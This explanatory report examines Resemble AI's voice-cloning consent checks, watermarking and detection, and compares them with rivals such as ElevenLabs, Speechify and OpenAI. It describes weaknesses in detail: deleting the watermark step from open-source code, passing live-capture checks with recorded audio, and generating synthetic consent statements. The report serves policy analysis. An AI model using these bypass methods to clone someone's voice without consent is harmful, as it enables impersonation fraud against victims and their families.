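# Resemble AI's Consent Safeguards and Voice-Cloning Misuse Policies

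## What did Resemble AI sell, and why did consent matter?

Zohaib Ahmed and Saqib Muhammad founded the speech technology company Resemble AI in Toronto and San Francisco in 2019. The company sold voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to make a model that speaks any text in that person's voice. Customers used the cloned voices in games, documentaries, advertisements and telephone systems. The company asked for proof that the speaker had agreed to the cloning, and it also built tools to mark and detect synthetic audio. In August 2026 it stopped selling voice generation to new customers and turned to detecting fakes. Anyone can still download its cloning models for free.

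### What goes in and what comes out

The customer supplies recordings of a person talking, and software reduces them to a compact description of how that voice sounds. Voicebot, a trade news site, interviewed the founders for *Resemble AI Turns Short Records into Synthetic Voices* (2019) and called this description "a kind of vocal fingerprint". Engineers often store it as a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a program can compare with those for other voices. The customer then types a sentence, and a speech generator reads it out in the copied voice. The speaker need never have said the words or been present at any stage. The founders told Voicebot that the recordings could come from anywhere, including very old, poor-quality audio.

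The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has fallen steeply. In 2019 Muhammad said it took less than ten minutes of audio. Customers later had to record around 25 sentences or upload at least three minutes of speech, then wait about an hour, according to VentureBeat's *Resemble AI launches tool to make AI voice clones in a minute*. The new tool needed only 10 seconds to a minute of audio. Resemble AI's *Create a voice*, an older set of instructions for programmers, describes a rapid clone, which needed 10 seconds of recordings and was ready in under a minute, and a more accurate professional clone, which needed at least 10 minutes of recordings and around 40 minutes of processing. The company's newer *Clone a Voice Overview* describes only the rapid kind, made from 10 seconds to three minutes of audio.

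Small samples were enough for professional work too. For the Netflix series *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, the company recreated the artist's voice from three minutes and 12 seconds of recordings from the 1970s and 80s, according to The Forge's *Resemble AI creates Andy Warhol docuseries narration* (2022). The engineers adjusted pitch and emotion, and used clips of another speaker to add human-like imperfections.

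Listeners often fail to recognize cloned voices. ASIS International's *Deepfake Identity Fraud* cites a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* in which participants correctly identified an AI-generated voice only about 60 percent of the time. They thought the AI-generated voice and its real counterpart were the same person about 80 percent of the time.

### What can go wrong without permission

Impersonation fraud is the harm with the clearest victims. *Deepfake Threat Report* relays Resemble AI's own count for 2025, which attributed 46 percent of audio deepfakes (synthetic recordings that pass for real ones) to financial fraud. Resemble AI's *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) documents a case in Singapore that September in which callers faked the caller ID to show a trusted name on victims' phones. They posed as the telecoms company M1 and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, using synthetic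 voices for the authority's officials. They warned of "suspicious activity" and urged victims to transfer money immediately to a "safe account". Thirteen people lost more than 360,000 Singapore dollars.

That case shows how a convincing voice helps a thief, but it is an imperfect example of cloning. The company's account doesn't identify any official whose voice the callers copied, and an invented voice might have worked just as well. Scams on families depend much more on copying a particular person's voice. Plushcap's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), a brief summary of Resemble AI's weekly incident log, lists a case in which a scammer deceived a San Francisco Bay Area mother with an AI clone of her daughter's voice.

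People can also use a voice clone to make someone appear to say something they never said, such as an insult, a confession or a political endorsement. This harms that person's reputation and anyone who believes the recording, even if no money changes hands.

Performers can lose work to voice cloning even when nobody is deceived. A studio that can generate new lines from an actor's old recordings can skip the next session and its fee. In 2019, Ahmed told Voicebot that the technology was a shift for all voice acting, and compared it to advances in visual technology, with which "actors do less work".

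The software performs the same operation in all of these cases as in the legitimate ones. A program can't determine from ten seconds of speech whether the speaker signed a contract or a stranger took the recording from a voicemail greeting, so a cloning company has to obtain evidence of permission separately from the audio it copies. Sometimes the speaker can't supply that evidence. Warhol died in 1987, so permission to recreate his voice could only come from someone acting on his behalf.

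### From game voices to detection

The founders began with video games. Studios shipped new material faster than they could record it, and as Ahmed (2026) put it in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, "human actors didn't scale". Early on, the company also released Resemblyzer, a free program for comparing voices. The company's paid service later required a consent clip, a recording of the speaker reading a statement that agrees to the cloning of their voice.

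Resemble AI added two more safeguards in 2023. One was PerTh, a watermark that places an inaudible signal in generated audio so that its origin can be checked. The name combines "perceptual" and "threshold". Ahmed (2024) explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time, an effect known as auditory masking. PerTh uses a neural network to write data where sounds would be hidden, at the frequencies most common in speech, and a matching program reads the data back. According to Ahmed, the program can recover the signal from any part of a clip except silence, and the signal survives changes of speed and conversion to compressed formats such as MP3.

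The other was Resemble Detect, which the company launched in July 2023 to classify audio files as real or fake. Ahmed told the senators that it was up to 98 percent accurate. A detector of this kind looks for traces of synthesis in any recording, so it can work on audio from other companies' generators, while a PerTh reader can only find a watermark that someone has added.

For three years, Resemble AI sold both voice clones and protection against them. In the spring of 2026, it still advertised clones made from 10 seconds of audio in *Resemble Voice Creation*, along with professional clones and voices designed from a written description. On June 10, it released a new version of its free multilingual model.

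### What changed on August 13, 2026

Ahmed announced in August that Resemble AI would stop selling voice generation to new customers but continue serving existing ones. The models it had already released would stay "open and free to use", and it would produce no new ones for commercial sale. Some cloning could therefore continue on the company's systems, and its cloning software would remain available.

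*Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026) announced the model released in June. The company later added a notice above the text, in which it said that it "does not sell" voice cloning or any other voice product and described the free code as an archive without support or updates. Taken together with Ahmed's post, this means that new customers can't buy the service, but existing customers can keep using it. The company also took down over 300 of its earlier articles about cloning and speech generation, and most of the old links now lead to the announcement, so its earlier practice is harder to reconstruct.

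Ahmed gave public need as the reason, writing that detection had begun as a companion to the voice work and had become what the world most needed from the company. He cited Resemble AI's own count of 821 documented attacks and at least 15,736 victims in the first half of 2026. One attack in six involved sexual imagery of adults or children made without consent.

The company built these counts from 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, so they leave out attacks that nobody reported. That gap could be large for corporate fraud. The researchers found only 15 public cases, 14 of which appeared in just one publication each, and the company suspects that firms keep quiet about their losses.

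The loss figures are harder to accept. Tom's Guide gives verified direct losses of $6.95 million for the half-year. By November, *The growing problem of knowing what's real* (Ahmed, 2026) cited more than 1,500 incidents and $1.5 billion in direct losses for 2026. The incident count had nearly doubled, while losses had grown more than two hundredfold. A few enormous frauds or a different way of counting could explain the gap, but Ahmed offered no explanation, and his company now makes its money from concern about deepfakes.

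The counts also don't show that voice cloning in particular had become more dangerous, because most of the roughly 3.46 million files behind the attacks were images and video. That supports Ahmed's case for widening detection beyond audio, but it is weaker as an explanation for giving up voice sales. The announcement contains no revenue figures from which to judge how much ordinary business reasons contributed.

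### Chatterbox and DramaBox

The free models belong to two families, Chatterbox and DramaBox. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Ahmed counts more than 17 million downloads of the company's open-source models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so this figure is not a count of users.

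Chatterbox needs even less audio than the paid rapid clone did. The model can imitate a voice from a clip of five to 20 seconds, without a separate training step. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox* promises "No API keys, no rate limits, no sign-ups." Its instructions tell users to supply a voice they "have permission to use", but the software doesn't check whether they do. The code's documentation, Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS*, has no consent step either, only a disclaimer: "Don't use this model to do bad things."

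Access to the smallest version, Chatterbox-Nano, is slightly more restricted. People must share their contact information to get the files, according to the model's page, also titled Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS*. The company therefore learns who downloaded the model, but not whose voice they intend to copy. Nano runs on an ordinary processor, producing speech three times faster than real time on eight cores, so cloning a voice with it doesn't require specialised hardware.

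DramaBox is built for acted speech. The user writes dialogue and stage directions, and can add a reference clip of about 10 seconds for the model to copy. Resemble AI's *DramaBox* also includes instructions for further training, which can add a specific speaker to the model. This documentation doesn't include a consent check either.

Both families do have the PerTh watermark, which is on by default. When a Hugging Face user complained about it in *Watermark*, a thread started by eugenc33, a Resemble AI employee defended it by saying that people could use voice cloning for fraud. But users can switch it off. The DramaBox documentation includes a setting that disables the watermark "for debugging". Chatterbox adds the watermark as the last step, after the model has generated the speech. Programmers noticed the weakness within weeks of the 2025 release. In *Chatterbox TTS*, a discussion started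 by pinter69, one asked why the company had bothered with a watermark that users could remove by editing the code.

The licences do little to close this gap. Chatterbox carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the software. Resemble AI calls removing the watermark "against the intended use", but the MIT licence has no condition against it. DramaBox has stricter terms because it is built on Lightricks' LTX-2 model and inherits that model's licence. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence's use restrictions in their own terms, according to the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB. A breach would not stop the program from running, though it might give the licensor grounds to sue if it can find the person responsible.

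According to Jin, an intact watermark shows only that Chatterbox generated the audio, not which version or customer produced it. It therefore can't identify who made a clip or show whether the speaker consented. Jin also acknowledged that the company had not yet published systematic tests against attacks designed to remove the watermark while preserving sound quality. Watermarking is on by default only in copies that people run themselves from the open-source release. Users of the version packaged by the chipmaker NVIDIA have to ask Resemble AI for access to its watermarking service.

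A consent check works on a hosted service because the company controls the computer. The customer sends recordings to Resemble AI's servers, which test the consent clip and don't make the voice if the test fails. The customer never has the model, so they can get around a refusal only by cheating the test. Someone who has downloaded Chatterbox has both the model and the code that runs it. Their recordings don't pass through the company's servers, so the company has no chance to refuse. If its engineers had written a consent check into the download, a user could have deleted it in the same way as the watermark step.

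Resemble AI writes on its current ethics page that its voice work required explicit consent and speaker verification (a software test of whether two recordings come from the same speaker) "before any clone could be created". That can describe only the hosted service, because the free models have no check. The August decision closed the hosted service to new customers, so newcomers can now clone a voice with Resemble AI's technology only by using the free models. Even if the company took those models down, it could not recall the copies people already have.

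## How did Resemble AI check consent, and what did its rules forbid?

Resemble AI's software checked a consent clip by comparing the voice in it with the voice in the customer's other recordings. The company's terms limited how customers could use a cloned voice, and its contracts made customers responsible for getting permission.

### From consent clip to refusal

The speaker had to read out a fixed sentence. The version in Resemble AI's help pages begins "I am aware that recordings of my voice will be used by Resemble" and then refers to training and creating a synthetic version of the voice. The customer uploaded the reading as an audio file, along with a second file of voice data. This requirement applied whether customers were cloning their own voice or someone else's.

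Programmers could do the same through the company's API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to a November 2025 copy of version 2.0.0 of the API documentation, each request to create a voice had a field for the consent clip. The programmer encoded the audio file as a long string of text and placed it in that field. They could also supply a web address to receive the result. The status "finished" meant the voice was ready, and "dataset_issue" meant there was a problem with the recordings. If the consent check failed, the status was "consent_validation_failed", with a description of the problem.

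Ahmed told the Senate subcommittee that the company blocked users from creating a voice if the consent clip didn't match their other recordings. He didn't say whether the software also transcribed the clip to check that the speaker had read the right words. Without that step, any recording of the right person would have passed. The API's error message refers to a "consent statement issue", which weakly suggests that the company checked the words.

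### How software compares two voices

The company did the matching with Resemblyzer, a free program it released in its early years, according to Ahmed's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024). Resemblyzer turns a recording into a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. PyPI's *Resemblyzer*, the program's page in a public index of Python software, recommends five to 30 seconds of speech for a voice profile. The program works best in English. Its listed author is Corentin Jemine, and the latest version dates from October 2023, according to Jemine's *resemblyzer 0.1.4* (2023).

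The program uses a training method that Wan, Wang and colleagues at Google described in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (2017). The method trains a neural network to place recordings of the same speaker close together and those of different speakers far apart, concentrating at each step on the examples that are hardest to verify. It cut the equal error rate by more than 10 percent compared with the team's earlier method. The equal error rate is the error rate when a program is set to wrongly accept impostors as often as it wrongly refuses genuine speakers.

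Programmers commonly compare two embeddings, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B is the sum you get by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With lists of two numbers instead of 256, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction.

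The software also needs a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose six customers each upload a consent clip. Three are honest, and their clips score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72 against their own recordings, with the 0.72 coming from a woman who has a cold. The other three have recordings of someone else and read the consent sentence themselves. They score 0.41, 0.58 and 0.78, with the 0.78 coming from a man trying to clone his brother's voice. A threshold of 0.70 accepts all the honest customers but also accepts this man. Raising it to 0.80 stops him but also rejects the woman with a cold, and no threshold can accept her and reject him because his score is higher than hers.

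In *Evaluation of Resemblyzer Ability to Authenticate the Person by Short Audio Records*, Trusov, Turuta and Uzlov give typical scores of 0.8 to 0.95 for the same speaker and 0.3 to 0.6 for different speakers. They describe 0.75 as a common threshold for prototypes. Other systems use different scales. Hiya's *Verification thresholds*, a guide to another voice-checking product, suggests starting at 0.5.

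The same researchers tested Resemblyzer on one man and one woman. No comparison between the two scored above 0.72, although a man and a woman are easy to tell apart. The program did poorly on single words lasting one to one and a half seconds, none of which reached 0.8 against a longer recording of the same speaker. Sixteen of 17 phrases lasting around three seconds did reach 0.8. Resemble AI's consent sentence takes roughly ten seconds to read, so clip length was probably not a problem.

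The company's public descriptions of its consent check don't include the threshold or any error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the company preferred to risk accepting impostors or refusing honest customers. It is also unclear whether the hosted service ran the publicly available version of Resemblyzer.

### What a match leaves open

A match is evidence that the same voice is in both files, but it doesn't show that the speaker was at a microphone when the customer made the request. The API accepted a file, which could have contained an old recording, an edited one or synthetic speech. Resemblyzer offers limited protection against synthetic speech. Its documentation calls its fake detection "modest" and includes a demonstration in which it misclassifies one of 12 clips. On an older version of its ethics page, Resemble AI wrote that its separate deepfake detector also helped prevent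 misuse, but it didn't specify whether the detector scanned consent clips.

The match doesn't establish who the speaker is either, because Resemble AI's sentence doesn't include a name. Microsoft's voice service uses a similar sentence, but its speakers state their first and last names and the company that will use the voice. Speakers can lie about their names, but a reviewer can at least compare a stated name with a contract.

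The sentence is also a weak record of agreement. Taken literally, it states only that the speaker is aware of the cloning. It doesn't name the customer who will control the voice or specify any use or time limit. Resemble AI's own rules required more. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an older help page, a customer could clone another person's voice only if that person consented and knew what the customer planned to do with it. In an article on licensing, Resemble AI said that voice licences typically limit how customers can use a voice and set out when the speaker can withdraw permission, but the consent sentence covers neither. If a customer pressured or misled someone into reading the sentence, that person's voice would still match as well as a willing speaker's.

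### Other ways to get a clone

Customers who had no recordings could make them on the company's website by reading sentences from the screen. The older FAQ listed a minimum of 50 sentences. Ahmed told the senators that the company's algorithm could easily detect misuse of this process. Someone trying to steal a voice from a podcast would be unlikely to have recordings of those exact sentences. The older ethics page called the set of sentences "unique", but it is unclear whether each customer got a different set. If everyone read the same sentences, an impostor could have prepared them in advance.

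Uploading existing audio was originally a feature of the Professional plan, and the company had to approve the data. The API later required customers to provide a consent clip unless they were "authorized uploaders", a term the documentation doesn't define. Ahmed's *Build Custom Neural Voices through Resemble's API* (2020) describes an earlier version of the service, in which customers cloning someone else's voice had to email the company for access and supply video or contractual proof of that person's consent. Authorized uploaders may have been customers who had passed a review of this kind.

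If authorized uploaders didn't have to send a consent clip, the software had no clip to compare with their recordings. That is hard to reconcile with the company's current statement that it required speaker verification before anyone could create a clone. The company may have made some other comparison for these customers, but it hasn't described one.

The company's staff handled large custom projects. Ahmed described a "rigorous process" to make sure customers had the proper consents from voice actors. A contract can cover payment and permitted uses, which a one-sentence clip can't, and it can also cover a dead speaker such as Andy Warhol.

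The terms of service may have given the company more discretion than its public promises suggested. In September 2024, Ahmed summed up the policy as "No permission? No voice cloning." But AiDOOS's *Enhancing Synthetic Voices with Resemble AI's AI Voice Generator* says that, under older terms, the company reserved the right to ask for the speaker's consent and usually accepted verbal consent. AiDOOS is a third party paraphrasing the terms, so the original wording may have been stricter.

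### The missing consent field

Resemble AI's newer instructions for programmers don't mention the consent clip. Version 2.0.0 of the documentation called the consent field "required", although its sample request left the field out. In a May 31, 2026 copy of Resemble AI's reference page *Create voice*, the only required field is the voice's name, and there is no field for consent. A November 2026 copy of Resemble AI's *Create Voice* page doesn't list one either. The company's newer cloning guide, also in a November 2026 copy, goes from preparing the audio to training the voice without a consent step. The only failure it covers is a problem with the recordings.

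This doesn't show that the company removed the check. It could have moved the consent step to another part of the service, or left a working field out of the documentation. The company's March 2026 data processing agreement still listed automated consent verification among its services. But a programmer who followed the new instructions would not have sent a consent clip. If the servers still required one with each request, the company's own examples would have failed for anyone who wasn't an authorized uploader.

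Resemble AI's update notes don't explain why the consent field was missing. *Upgraded voice flow and deprecation of legacy voices* (2026), dated June 29, announced that the company had "streamlined" voice creation. A day later, *Default to rapid voice type for API-created voices* (2026) announced that the API would make rapid clones unless customers chose otherwise. Neither note mentions consent, and the company's *Changelog*, which covers July 2023 to May 2024, has no entry on it. The company doesn't appear to have explained the omission anywhere else. The field was already missing from the May page, before either note was published and at least ten weeks before the August withdrawal, while new customers could still buy clones.

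### What customers could not do with a voice

The terms of service also restricted what customers could do with the voices they made. In the version that Ahmed gave the senators in 2024, customers could not use them to:

- claim to represent a person, company or authority without explicit authorization, or impersonate someone to gain information or privileges illegally
- spread hate speech
- engage in discrimination, libel, terrorism or violence
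- spread unattributed content or misrepresent its source
- exploit or manipulate children
- make unsolicited calls or send mass messages
- deceive or deliberately mislead people.

The older FAQ also ruled out cloning a celebrity's voice to impersonate them.

Taken literally, the ban on deception prohibited some of the company's own business. Ahmed told the same senators that large customers used cloned voices extensively in red-team exercises, simulated attacks that test an organisation's security. Tests with cloned voices work by deceiving employees. The employer's permission presumably made this acceptable, but only the rule on impersonation includes an exception for authorization.

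The current ethics page has a shorter list, written for a company that sells detection. Customers can't use the products to enrol or verify someone's voice or likeness without consent, or to track people without a lawful basis. They also can't profile or discriminate against people based on protected characteristics, or use detection results to misrepresent anyone. The list no longer mentions hate speech or unsolicited calls, although existing customers can still generate speech. Section 8 of the main Terms of Service separately covers acceptable use, and Resemble AI (2026) also applies it to developers who receive free credits under its Builders Grant.

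Under its grant terms, Resemble AI can monitor how recipients use its services, and if it suspects a violation, it can demand information within five business days. It can also suspend their access or end the grant. The company doesn't appear to have publicised a case in which it suspended or sued a customer for misusing a cloned voice. It may have closed accounts privately, but no public record shows how often it enforced its rules.

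### Who has to obtain permission?

Resemble AI's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026), last updated on March 17, makes the customer legally responsible for obtaining consent. Before sending any voice data for cloning, the customer must lawfully obtain explicit consent from the voice's owner. The agreement follows the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. The customer is the "controller", who decides why and how to use someone's personal data, and Resemble AI is the "processor", which handles the data on the customer's instructions.

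Although Resemble AI runs the software, the customer must also provide safeguards for automated decisions that rely on the consent check. People affected by such a decision must be able to ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

This arrangement works badly for someone whose voice a customer has cloned without permission. If the victim asks Resemble AI to delete the clone, the company must forward the request to the customer who cloned the voice. It can't reply to the victim unless that customer tells it to or the law requires it. Resemble AI could still act against the customer for breaking its terms, but the agreement doesn't give the victim a direct way to have the clone deleted.

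An annex to the agreement describes consent verification as "automated validation of voice clone consent authenticity", without explaining the method. The company keeps each consent recording for as long as the voice model exists. It archives models after a customer leaves, but deletes them within 30 days if the customer asks. A fraudster could therefore request deletion of the clone, and the company would no longer have to keep the recording used to pass the consent check. Backups last 90 days and usage logs 12 months, so investigators would have limited time to find what remained.

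Resemble AI's *Understanding the Importance of Consent for Voice Cloning* promises speakers that the company anonymises their audio. This is hard to reconcile with the data processing agreement, which classes voice prints as biometric data. Removing a name from the file doesn't make the recording anonymous if software can still recognise the speaker's voice, and the consent check relies on software doing so.

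### Consent for identity enrolment

Resemble AI's current consent rule concerns identity enrolment, which means storing a profile of someone's voice or face so that software can match later recordings against it. Its product for this, Resemble Identity, also uses Resemblyzer. Customers can enrol a speaker from four seconds of audio and set the threshold for a match, according to a May 2026 copy of Resemble AI's product page, *Resemble Identity*.

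On its current ethics page, Resemble AI promises to enrol a person's voice or likeness only with their explicit consent. The Builders Grant terms also forbid developers from enrolling or authenticating anyone without that person's informed consent.

But the May product page also advertised a fraud watchlist. Customers could enrol the voices of "known bad actors" and receive an alert whenever one of those voices turned up again, whatever name the caller gave. Few fraudsters would consent to being enrolled, so if the company still offers watchlists, either the watchlists break its consent rule or the rule has an exception that the ethics page leaves out.

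The company's new integration with Microsoft Teams raises a similar problem. Users can enrol their own face and voice before a meeting, according to a November 2026 company post reproduced in Releasebot's *Resemble Release Notes* (2026). A meeting organiser can also add someone the system doesn't recognise, after confirming that the person is genuine. The post doesn't describe a step for getting that person's consent.

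## How well did the check hold up, and how does it compare with rivals' checks?

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products for consumers, assessed Resemble AI and five rivals in a report it released in March 2025. Its testers got past Resemble AI's check with recorded audio, although the clone they made was unconvincing. Four of the rivals had no technical check. By late 2026, some companies had stronger checks than the one Resemble AI had described, but even those could accept a synthetic consent clip.

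### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, as a stranger might with a podcast recording. The report concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

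Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They relied on self-attestation. Testers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

Resemble AI required users to record audio live through a microphone for a first clone instead of uploading a file. The testers used a recording of the employee in place of a live speaker, and the service accepted it. IT Brew reported that the testers didn't find the resulting impersonation "compelling".

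Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, asked for a recorded consent statement and built the clone from that recording, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*. A stranger with a podcast recording wouldn't have the podcaster reading the statement, but could generate it with another company's cloning tool. IT Brew describes this as an easy way around the check, while NBC Miami calls the check "somewhat effective" and difficult to defeat by any other method. Consumer Reports' test supports IT Brew's view, since four other products in it would clone a voice for anyone who ticked a box, and three of them were free.

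Users could also easily stay anonymous. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address. ElevenLabs charged $5 to make a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1. Fees that small won't deter a fraudster, though a card payment gives investigators a record to trace.

### How much can one test show?

One attempt was enough to test each of the four products that relied on self-attestation, because the testers could see that the products made no further checks after the user ticked the consent box.

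For Resemble AI, the result proves that recorded audio could pass the check, but not how often. A check that stopped 19 out of 20 recordings could still have let this one through. The clone's poor quality is also hard to interpret. Re-recording sound from a loudspeaker adds noise and echo, so live capture may have given some protection by degrading the audio. The software may also have handled that particular voice badly. Even a clone that disappoints a tester might fool a frightened parent on the phone.

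The test reveals even less about the consent clip. Ahmed had told senators in April 2024 that users had to provide one, but neither IT Brew nor NBC Miami mentions one in describing how the testers used Resemble AI. The testers may have used a method that didn't require a clip, or the journalists may have left out that detail. Speaker matching would have been little help against genuine recordings of the employee.

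For Descript, IT Brew presents the synthetic consent statement as a weakness that Consumer Reports pointed out, not as something the testers tried.

These uncertainties help explain why NBC Miami and Consumer Reports gave different counts. Consumer Reports faulted four of the six products for lacking basic steps, while NBC Miami reported that five, those four and Resemble AI, had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Both counts are defensible, since Resemble AI had a barrier and the testers got past it.

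A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC News that the company had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation, but the quoted statement doesn't address how the testers got past live capture. The other five companies didn't immediately respond to The Register, although several had defended their practices when Consumer Reports questioned them in November 2024. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, some companies never answered Consumer Reports, so the assessment is less complete on what companies did internally.

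ElevenLabs gave the fullest reply, summarised in Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. It said it screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and used a "voice CAPTCHA" to verify speakers. It was also adding signed records of origin to its audio files under the C2PA industry standard. But the voice CAPTCHA applied only to its more elaborate clones, not to those users could make by ticking a box.

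Consumer Reports wanted companies to require unique consent statements and to watermark their audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Gradient Flow lists further recommendations, including collecting card details, checking customers' identities and flagging harmful text before the software reads it out.

### ElevenLabs' two levels of checking

ElevenLabs still makes some clones on the user's word alone. Its instant clones need as little as 10 seconds of audio, uploaded or recorded. The user confirms that they have the right and consent to clone the voice, according to a November 2026 copy of ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*. Consumer Reports had criticised the same kind of self-attestation 20 months earlier.

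In a general guide to its voices, ElevenLabs lists among its security measures that instant clones don't perfectly resemble the original voice. That safeguard has weakened as cloning has improved, and the company now reports that some users get "excellent results" from only 30 seconds of audio. In *Voice cloning API*, an ElevenLabs guide for programmers, Limebear advises readers to treat weak consent requirements as "a red flag", which is awkward advice from a company that sells instant clones.

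ElevenLabs' professional clones require at least 30 minutes of audio and a voice CAPTCHA. The user has to read a prompt aloud within 10 seconds, and software compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. A user who fails gets four more attempts. ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning* shows that these clones aren't available on the Free and Starter plans.

ElevenLabs lets customers make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if someone else has agreed to be cloned, according to the company's *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* An actor working for a studio would have to make the clone in their own account and share it through a private link. The actor would then hold the clone, whereas under Resemble AI's system the studio could hold both the clone and the consent clip.

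ElevenLabs' voice CAPTCHA is less strict through the API than on the website. The website records the user through the browser's microphone, but the API accepts the recording as a file, according to *Verify PVC verification captcha*. That makes it harder to be sure that someone has just spoken the words.

ElevenLabs is also inconsistent about what happens after five failures. Its general guide sends the user to staff for manual verification, and its *Request PVC manual verification* describes how to submit documents for this. But its *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* says the user can simply try again after 24 hours.

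If an impostor had a 2 percent chance of passing on each attempt, they would have about a 10 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 50 attempts over ten days. This assumes the attempts are independent, which probably exaggerates the risk because a poor imitation tends to fail for the same reason every time.

ElevenLabs blocks some voices even if the user claims to have permission. In 2024, robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told Democratic primary voters not to vote, and Biometric Update links ElevenLabs to the scheme. ElevenLabs' *Safety*, in a November 2026 copy, describes a block on celebrities and other "high risk" voices. Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) covers a test that year in which ElevenLabs blocked the voices of US and UK politicians but not those of politicians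 from continental Europe. It is unclear how far the company has extended the block since then. Blocking celebrities also does not protect private individuals, such as the Bay Area daughter whose cloned voice deceived her mother.

The clearest change since the Consumer Reports test is a watermark. Sood (2026) reported in June, in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, that ElevenLabs was adding Google's inaudible signal to its audio. Limebear says every clip now carries it and that ElevenLabs offers a tool for detecting it. The company also says it can trace any clip to the user who generated it and that it vets customers at sign-up, though it doesn't explain how. Tracing works only after someone has made the clone, and it may not identify the person if the customer opened the account under a false name.

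### Speechify, OpenAI and Microsoft

Speechify had one of the weakest checks in the 2025 test and now has one of the strictest. Its API used to accept the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. Since September 23, 2026, programmers have had to request a phrase from Speechify, record the speaker reading it and send back the recording, according to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Software transcribes the recording to check the words, then compares the voice with the sample submitted for cloning. Each phrase works only once and soon expires.

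Speechify normally gives programmers 12 months to adapt to such changes. It allowed less time for this one because it considered cloning without a consent check "a safety liability". The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had filed a complaint in July alleging that Speechify relied on little more than a tick box. Speechify doesn't mention the complaint in its instructions, so any connection is a guess.

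Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any made without permission. The instructions cover only the API, so it is unclear whether Speechify's consumer apps have the same check. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes the process as putting the speaker in front of a microphone, but the API accepts an audio file, so it can't guarantee that this happened. The company also refuses permission relayed by someone else. That rule blocks a common excuse, but it would also rule out a project like the Warhol series, in which the speaker is dead.

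OpenAI uses a fixed consent sentence, available in 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the system rejects any recording that departs from the script. The customer uploads the consent recording with a voice sample of up to 60 seconds, and both must come from the same speaker. The customer can use one consent recording for several attempts to clone the voice.

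OpenAI's consent sentence names OpenAI but not the speaker or the customer, so a recording an actor made for one customer would also have the right words for another. The company relies more on limiting access. Only eligible customers can clone voices from recordings, and each organisation can make at most 20 cloned voices. Any API customer can design a voice from a written description without a consent recording, but OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person.

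For personal voices, Microsoft requires the customer to enter the speaker's and company's names as the speaker says them in the consent statement. A recording made for one company would therefore contain the wrong company name if another tried to use it. The customer can record the statement on Microsoft's website or upload it, and Microsoft uses it to verify that the same person is speaking in the training audio.

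### Fresh phrases and live microphones

When a consent check uses a fixed sentence, anyone who gets hold of a recording of someone reading it can submit that recording again. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" to prevent this.

A language model writes two new sentences for each session. The first states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday subject, such as food or the weather, and adds a wider range of speech sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and speech recognition software checks their words against the text. If they match, cloning can begin. One of the sample sentences gives consent to use Chatterbox, Resemble AI's free model.

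The new wording makes old recordings useless because the speaker has never said those sentences. Hugging Face also recommends accepting audio only from a microphone, so that nobody can upload an edited file. Its demonstration clones the voice from the consent recording itself, as Descript did, so there is no second file that could contain another person's voice. Programmers can adapt the code to clone from other recordings, but they would then need speaker matching, which Hugging Face mentions only as a possible improvement.

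As with any consent check, a company could enforce the gate only on a hosted service.

The table compares the designs as of late 2026, except that Descript's row describes the product Consumer Reports tested, and Resemble AI's describes its hosted service before the company closed it to new customers. "Unknown" marks points that are unclear from the public descriptions.

| Service | Consent statement | Fixed or fresh phrase | Speaker match | Live capture | Limits on who may clone | Blocked voices |
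|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | Yes, but missing from 2026 API instructions | Fixed | Yes | For a first clone in the 2025 test; API accepted files | Speaker had to consent | Rule against impersonating celebrities; software block unknown |
| ElevenLabs, instant | No, self-attestation | None | None described | No | User must claim consent | Celebrities and other high-risk voices |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Self-attestation plus a spoken prompt | Unknown whether the prompt changes | Yes | On the website; API accepts files | Own voice only | Celebrities and other high-risk voices |
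| Speechify API | Yes | Fresh, single use | Yes | No, accepts files | Paid plans; speaker must consent in person | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Yes | Fixed | Yes | No, accepts files | Eligible customers; 20 voices per organisation | Unknown |
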